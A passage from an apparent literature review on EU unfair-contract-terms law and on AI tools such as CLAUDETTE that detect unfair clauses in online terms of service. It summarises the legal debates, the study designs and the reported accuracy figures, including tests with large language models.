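- Non-arbitrariness: the company can raise the price only for reasons it has given in advance.

In response to the criticism about descriptions, the authors find that the law already recognises that someone always has to choose the words, order and format of a disclosure, and that it tries to regulate those choices for the consumer's benefit. They add that software working for consumers can now reinforce these efforts, for example by checking contract terms automatically.

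They answer the criticism about power mainly by appealing to non-arbitrariness. The term "We may raise the price whenever we like" is short, plain and easy to find, but it leaves the decision entirely to the company. Better wording cannot fix that. The company has to give up some of its freedom to set the price, so a duty of transparency changes what it may do. They conclude that transparency in this sense comes very close to fairness and need not be the softer option critics think it is.

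This also partly answers the objection that nobody reads the terms. A ban on arbitrary price rises protects subscribers who never open the contract, and software can read it for them. Marotta-Wurgler's finding about people who did read the licence is harder to answer, because an app's warning may not stop them from buying either. Such software may therefore achieve more when used by consumer organisations and authorities that can challenge a term for everyone.

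Wiewiórowska-Domagalska (2024), in *Lost in information*, is more sceptical of what she calls the "transparency dogma". She argues that the EU adopted the Unfair Contract Terms Directive to make up for consumers' weak bargaining power, and that the Court of Justice has since treated it as a remedy for their lack of information as well. The danger is that a court will excuse a harsh term because it is clear, as the directive allows for terms on price and the main subject matter. The broad notion of transparency would reduce this danger because fewer terms would count as transparent. Her criticism remains strong if courts adopt only the notions about wording and layout.

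### Reinterpreting the law or replacing it

In the 2023 chapter, Jabłonowska concludes that the existing rules are a useful starting point and could protect consumers better under "a more radical re-interpretation". She suggests bold readings of "transparency" and of the "reasonable expectations" that digital services must meet. She also suggests that courts adopt the idea of digital asymmetry when applying the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive.

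Helberger, Micklitz and four colleagues developed this idea in *EU consumer protection* (2021), a study for BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, which planned to use it in a campaign to change the law. They argue that personalisation sorts people by proxies, such as browsing habits, and applies a standard tactic to each group rather than treating people as individuals, so anyone may be vulnerable at some point. They therefore want oversight of these systems as a whole as well as rights for individuals.

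A shopping app might learn that a customer buys most freely after midnight and start showing her countdown offers then. Under the usual test, the company can argue that a reasonably observant person would ignore a countdown. A court that accepted digital asymmetry would instead ask whether the company had exploited its control over the data, the timing and the screen.

Jabłonowska points out that consumer law already contains a broad idea of vulnerability, because it assumes that consumers have fewer resources than traders to avoid harm or respond to it. But judges must still apply the average-consumer standard, because it is written into the directive. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice kept that standard but took a small step towards the broader idea by accepting that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. It did not presume that everyone is in a weaker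 position online.

BEUC wants new legislation. Its *Consultation paper REFIT consumer law digital fairness* (2023) called for specific prohibitions, a general duty of "fairness by design", and a review of basic concepts including "consumer" and "average consumer". BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) cites a European Commission review which found that unfair online practices cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year, that the law has gaps, and that it is unclear how the law applies to digital markets. This uncertainty is a good argument for legislation, since a company can dispute a bold reading of an old rule for years but has less room to dispute an explicit ban. The €7.9 billion figure is weaker support, because poor enforcement of existing rules could also explain those losses.

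Jabłonowska also notes criticism of how the Digital Services Act relates to older EU laws. The Act bans "dark patterns", website designs that manipulate users' choices, but the ban excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR already covers.

The Commission's planned Digital Fairness Act will face the same difficulty. In February 2026 the think tank CERRE recommended that the Act deal expressly with the overlap with sector-specific rules. It also proposed treating minors as potentially vulnerable throughout consumer law and banning advertisements based on profiling when a trader is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. As of December 2026, the Act is not yet law. Even if the Commission proposes it by the end of the year as planned, the European Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text, which usually takes more than a year. Courts therefore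 still have to work with the directives that Jabłonowska analyses.

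## Experiments on detecting unfair contract terms with AI

### AI as a counter-power to business

Few consumers read terms of service, and consumer authorities lack the staff to check them all. *The Force Awakens* (Lippi, Contissa et al., 2020) argues that AI can help with both problems and so give consumers a "counter-power" to business. Jabłonowska and her co-authors accept that some laws may need to change, but think new laws alone would not correct the imbalance between consumers and business, because rights do little for people who do not know about them or cannot easily use them.

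For example, the meditation app Headspace let users opt out of arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court, but only if they wrote to the company within 30 days. Users who didn't notice the clause in time lost the option. The authors imagine an app that would spot such a clause and offer to send the opt-out, or report suspect terms to the authorities. Authorities could run similar software across the web so their lawyers could focus on the clauses it flagged.

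The authors distinguish such tools from AI products that consumers merely find useful. A personalised book recommendation can benefit both the reader and the shop, but a warning that an advertisement may be unfair benefits only the consumer. Businesses have little reason to supply such warnings, so the authors call for public funding and research partnerships, as the 2022 article on pricing later did. They see the need for expertise as a major obstacle, since lawyers must label many examples before software can learn from them.

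Poland's National Information Processing Institute (OPI PIB) reports that its ARBUZ system, a similar tool that is separate from CLAUDETTE, has for several years helped the Polish consumer authority find illegal clauses.

Jabłonowska's seven co-authors on the 2020 article had written the first CLAUDETTE journal paper without her. Micklitz and Pałka had also co-written a 2017 article on the digital control of unfair terms. Jabłonowska had joined the group by May 2019, when it submitted *The Force Awakens*.

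### How CLAUDETTE flags a clause

First, lawyers go through a set of contracts and label the sentences that fall into certain categories. The later studies use nine, covering clauses under which:

- disputes go to a court outside the consumer's country
- foreign law governs the contract
- the provider limits its liability
- the provider can end the contract or the user's access
- the provider can change the contract or the service
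- the provider can remove the user's content
- the consumer must go to arbitration before going to court
- the consumer accepts the terms merely by using the service
- accepting the terms also means accepting the privacy policy.

The lawyers also grade each labelled sentence as clearly fair, potentially unfair or clearly unfair. They grade a clause that sends disputes to a foreign court as clearly unfair, but one that applies foreign law as only potentially unfair.

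Spotify's terms show how much the exact wording matters. In the English version, the user's agreement with the company included the terms and the privacy policy. The lawyers labelled this as potentially unfair because it bundles consent to data processing with acceptance of the contract. The German version mentioned the terms and any further agreement that the user accepts, but left out the privacy policy, so the lawyers did not give it that label. The researchers suspect that people familiar with German law drafted the German version rather than just translating the English.

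Next, a program called a classifier learns from the labels. The studies that Jabłonowska co-wrote usually use a support vector machine, a fairly simple method. It records which words and short phrases occur in each sentence and learns how strongly each one counts towards a flag. Phrases such as "at any time" and "to the maximum extent permitted by law" count heavily. The classifier then scores the sentences of a new contract and flags those above a threshold. It detects only wording similar to what the lawyers marked and does not apply the legal test of good faith and imbalance.

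Researchers judge the results by recall, the share of unfair sentences that the software finds, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high.

### Testing the software on new markets

In *Assessing the Cross-Market Generalization Capability of the CLAUDETTE System*, Jabłonowska, Lagioia and colleagues (2021) tested whether a classifier trained on contracts from sectors such as social networks and games would fail on a bank's contract. They added 42 contracts from health and finance companies to an existing set of 100, giving 142 in total, all in English. For each sector in turn, they trained the classifier on the contracts from all other sectors and tested it on that sector's contracts.

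| Sector | Contracts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 24 | 0.685 | 0.809 | 0.741 |
| Games | 18 | 0.629 | 0.849 | 0.723 |
| Finance | 21 | 0.689 | 0.739 | 0.713 |
| Travel | 8 | 0.597 | 0.778 | 0.675 |

The paper describes this performance as satisfying, especially the recall. The software found roughly three-quarters or more of the unfair sentences in every sector, but between 31% and 40% of its flags were wrong. The travel result is the least reliable, because the sector had only eight contracts and two of them, from Airbnb and Expedia, produced about two-thirds of the false alarms. The paper gives no score for a classifier trained on the same sector, so it does not show how much accuracy is lost by moving to a new one.

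The software makes many of its errors because it relies on wording. The games company Supercell promised that nothing in its terms would exclude its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. The software flagged this promise because it uses the same words as clauses that do exclude liability. It also flagged a clause from the payment company Transferwise that capped the customer's liability for unauthorised payments at €50, a limit set by EU payment law for the customer's benefit. It missed a clause in which Hexoskin, which sells wearable health devices, disclaimed liability for health problems resulting from training programmes.

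### A survey of 100 contracts

Lagioia, Jabłonowska and colleagues (2022), in *AI in Search of Unfairness in Consumer Contracts*, used the labels to study what online companies put in their terms. They analysed 100 contracts from nine sectors, which the project had collected over three years from 2017. They found a potentially or clearly unfair clause in 2,346 of the 21,063 sentences (11.1%), and looked more closely at five kinds of clause.

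| Kind of clause | Clauses | Contracts containing it |
|---|---|---|
| Limitation of liability | 629 | 98 |
| Unilateral termination | 420 | 93 |
| Unilateral change | 344 | 97 |
| Content removal | 216 | 83 |
| Arbitration | 106 | 43 |

They divided the liability clauses into more specific practices, since one long sentence may exclude several kinds of claim. Vague, general exclusions were the most common, at almost 20% of the instances they counted. The only two practices they class as clearly unfair were rare. Exclusions for gross negligence made up 0.19% of instances and those for injury or intentional harm 1.08%, so a clause like Flo's, which excluded liability for injury and death, is unusual. All ten contracts for productivity tools, including Dropbox's, disclaimed liability for lost or damaged data. The researchers object that a file-storage company should be expected to protect its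 customers' files.

The survey is good evidence of what these 100 contracts contained. It is weaker support for the paper's broader claim that AI can provide such insights, because the counts come from the lawyers' labels and not from the software. The paper reports that CLAUDETTE found about 80% of the potentially unfair clauses, ranging from 72.7% for arbitration to 89.7% for jurisdiction. These figures measure only recall, so they don't show how often the software wrongly flagged other clauses.

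### Contracts in four languages

The EU has 24 official languages, and labelling a new set of contracts in each would take lawyers a great deal of time. In *A Corpus for Multilingual Analysis of Online Terms of Service* (2021), Drazewski, Galassi and colleagues, again including Jabłonowska, tested whether software could copy the labels from English instead. They chose 25 contracts that existed in English, German, Italian and Polish, and native-speaking legal experts labelled all 100 documents.

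The software translated each German, Italian or Polish sentence into English, matched it with a similar sentence in the English contract, and copied any label from that sentence. Measured against the experts' own labels, the copied labels had an F1 score of 0.91 for German and Polish and 0.94 for Italian. These scores are much higher than those in the cross-market study because matching sentences is easier than deciding whether they are unfair.

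Copying labels from one language version to another causes errors where the versions differ. In its English terms, the review site Yelp reserved the right to change or close its service without notice or liability. The Polish version did not mention liability, so one of the English labels did not apply.

#### Four ways to move from English

Galassi and colleagues extended the set to 50 contracts, or 200 documents, and used it to train and test classifiers. Their study appeared online in April 2024 and in print in 2025. They compared four methods, with these F1 scores:

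| Method | German | Italian | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts label contracts in the new language, and a new classifier learns from them | 0.638 | 0.621 | 0.630 |
| Software copies the English labels onto those contracts, and a new classifier learns from them | 0.620 | 0.604 | 0.619 |
| Software translates the labelled English contracts, and a new classifier learns from the translations | 0.620 | 0.612 | 0.608 |
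| Software translates the contract to be checked into English, and the English classifier checks it | 0.677 | 0.644 | 0.645 |

The scores in the last two rows are for Google Translate. The last method takes the least work because it needs no new labels and no new classifier, yet it did at least as well as the first. Its lead was statistically significant for German. For every 100 unfair sentences in the German contracts, it found about 69 and raised about 35 false alarms, while the classifier trained on German labels found about 62 and raised about 31.

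The scores depended on the quality of the translation. With Apache Joshua, an older translation program, they fell to between 0.51 and 0.54, significantly below those of the first method in all three languages. Opus-MT, a free modern program, did about as well as Google Translate for German and Italian but scored only 0.575 for Polish.

The result makes sense because the classifier relies on stock phrases. At least 68 of the 150 German, Italian and Polish documents were translations from English, so translating them back probably restores many of the phrases it has learned. This method also avoids the problem with Spotify's terms. Copying labels could mark the German sentence for a reference to the privacy policy that it does not contain, whereas translation lets the software check the content of the German version.

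This could save a lot of work for consumer organisations working in smaller languages. But the finding may not apply to a contract that a Polish shop wrote in Polish under Polish law, because its wording may not translate into the usual English phrases. The study could not test this, because every contract had to exist in all four languages. "No loss of accuracy" is also relative to a classifier trained in the local language, and even the best method missed about three in ten unfair sentences.

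### What a flag means

A flag only predicts how the project's lawyers would label a sentence, so it has no more legal force than their labels do.

The lawyers' labels are also deliberately broad. The note-taking service Evernote promised to notify users of significant changes to its terms and, where required, to ask for their consent. The lawyers labelled this sentence potentially unfair because the project's guidelines require that label for every clause on unilateral change, though a court might well accept it. In the English contracts used by Galassi and colleagues, only 256 of the 1,508 unfairness labels have the worst grade. The classifier merges the two unfair grades, so a user cannot tell from its flag whether a clause is clearly unlawful or merely worth checking.

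In the original CLAUDETTE study, the lawyers applied their guidelines consistently. Their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.871, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Their labels are therefore a sound basis for comparing programs, but judges might not agree with them.

The sample is also narrow, since most of the contracts come from well-known services such as Amazon, Facebook and Uber, which can afford specialist lawyers. A small online shop may use different wording, and companies change their terms over time. *Efficient Prompt Optimisation for Legal Text Classification with Proxy Prompt Evaluator* (2025) cites earlier research that found these classifiers highly sensitive to small changes in wording. A company might therefore avoid a flag by rephrasing a clause without making it fairer.

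The experiments measure only detection. They do not test whether a warning changes what consumers do or whether flags help authorities get more unfair terms removed.

### Tests with large language models

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can follow written instructions, so they might find unfair clauses without thousands of labelled examples. *Is It Worth Using LLMs for Unfair Clause Detection* (Panarelli, Galassi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the 142 English contracts. Lagioia, Lippi, Pałka and Sartor were among the co-authors, but Jabłonowska was not.

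They compared seven large language models with older, smaller BERT-type models that they fine-tuned, or trained further, on the labelled sentences. About 92% of the sentences in the contracts were fair, so a program could get a high overall score while missing many unfair ones. The macro-F1 score is more informative because it gives every category equal weight. On this measure, the best BERT-type model scored 77.9 out of 100, and the best large language model, Qwen-32B, scored 72. A support vector machine like the one in the original CLAUDETTE system scored 61.

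The large models did best when the researchers split the task in two, asking first whether a sentence concerned a given topic and only then whether it was unfair. Without this split, they often marked unrelated sentences as unfair. They took at least a second per sentence, while the fine-tuned models took one or two milliseconds.

The team chose to focus on small, freely available models that civil society groups could afford to run. The largest had 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and the researchers compressed it to fit their hardware. The study therefore provides little evidence about the strongest models, but it shows that fine-tuned models can clearly beat the older kind of classifier used in the multilingual study. Researchers have yet to test whether translation into English would still cause no loss of accuracy with these better classifiers.

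Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues (2025), in *Text to Trust*, tested commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini. They used a CLAUDETTE dataset of 9,414 labelled clauses and set aside about a tenth of it for testing. Without any examples, the five OpenAI models found 89% to 92% of the unfair clauses, but most of the clauses they flagged were not unfair. The best, o3-mini, had a precision of 43% and an F1 score of 58%, compared with 89% for a fine-tuned BERT model.

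That gap is misleading because, judging by the published figures, about half the clauses in BERT's test were unfair, compared with 11% in the test for the OpenAI models. False alarms lower precision more when most clauses are fair. If BERT made errors at the same rates on a set with 11% unfair clauses, its precision would fall to about 49% and its F1 score to about 63%, only slightly ahead of o3-mini. OpenAI has also released much stronger models since then.

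Researchers were still using the CLAUDETTE data and categories in 2026. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.499 for the model Jev on 1,607 test items, which cannot be compared directly with the 2025 results because the test sets and scoring differ. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) turns eight of the categories into written instructions for a language model. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) similarly uses language models to match platforms' terms with the categories in the Digital Services Act's public database of moderation decisions.

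A model can also work from the law itself instead of from labelled clauses. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compares how two Chinese models, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.5, turned Article 3 of the Unfair Contract Terms Directive into formal logic. Their versions differed on when a term counts as "not individually negotiated". GLM's version required at least one of two conditions, one of which was that the trader had drafted the term in advance, while Kimi's required both. Under the directive, a term always counts if the trader drafted it in advance and the consumer could not influence it. Kimi's version could therefore wrongly exclude ordinary terms of service from review.
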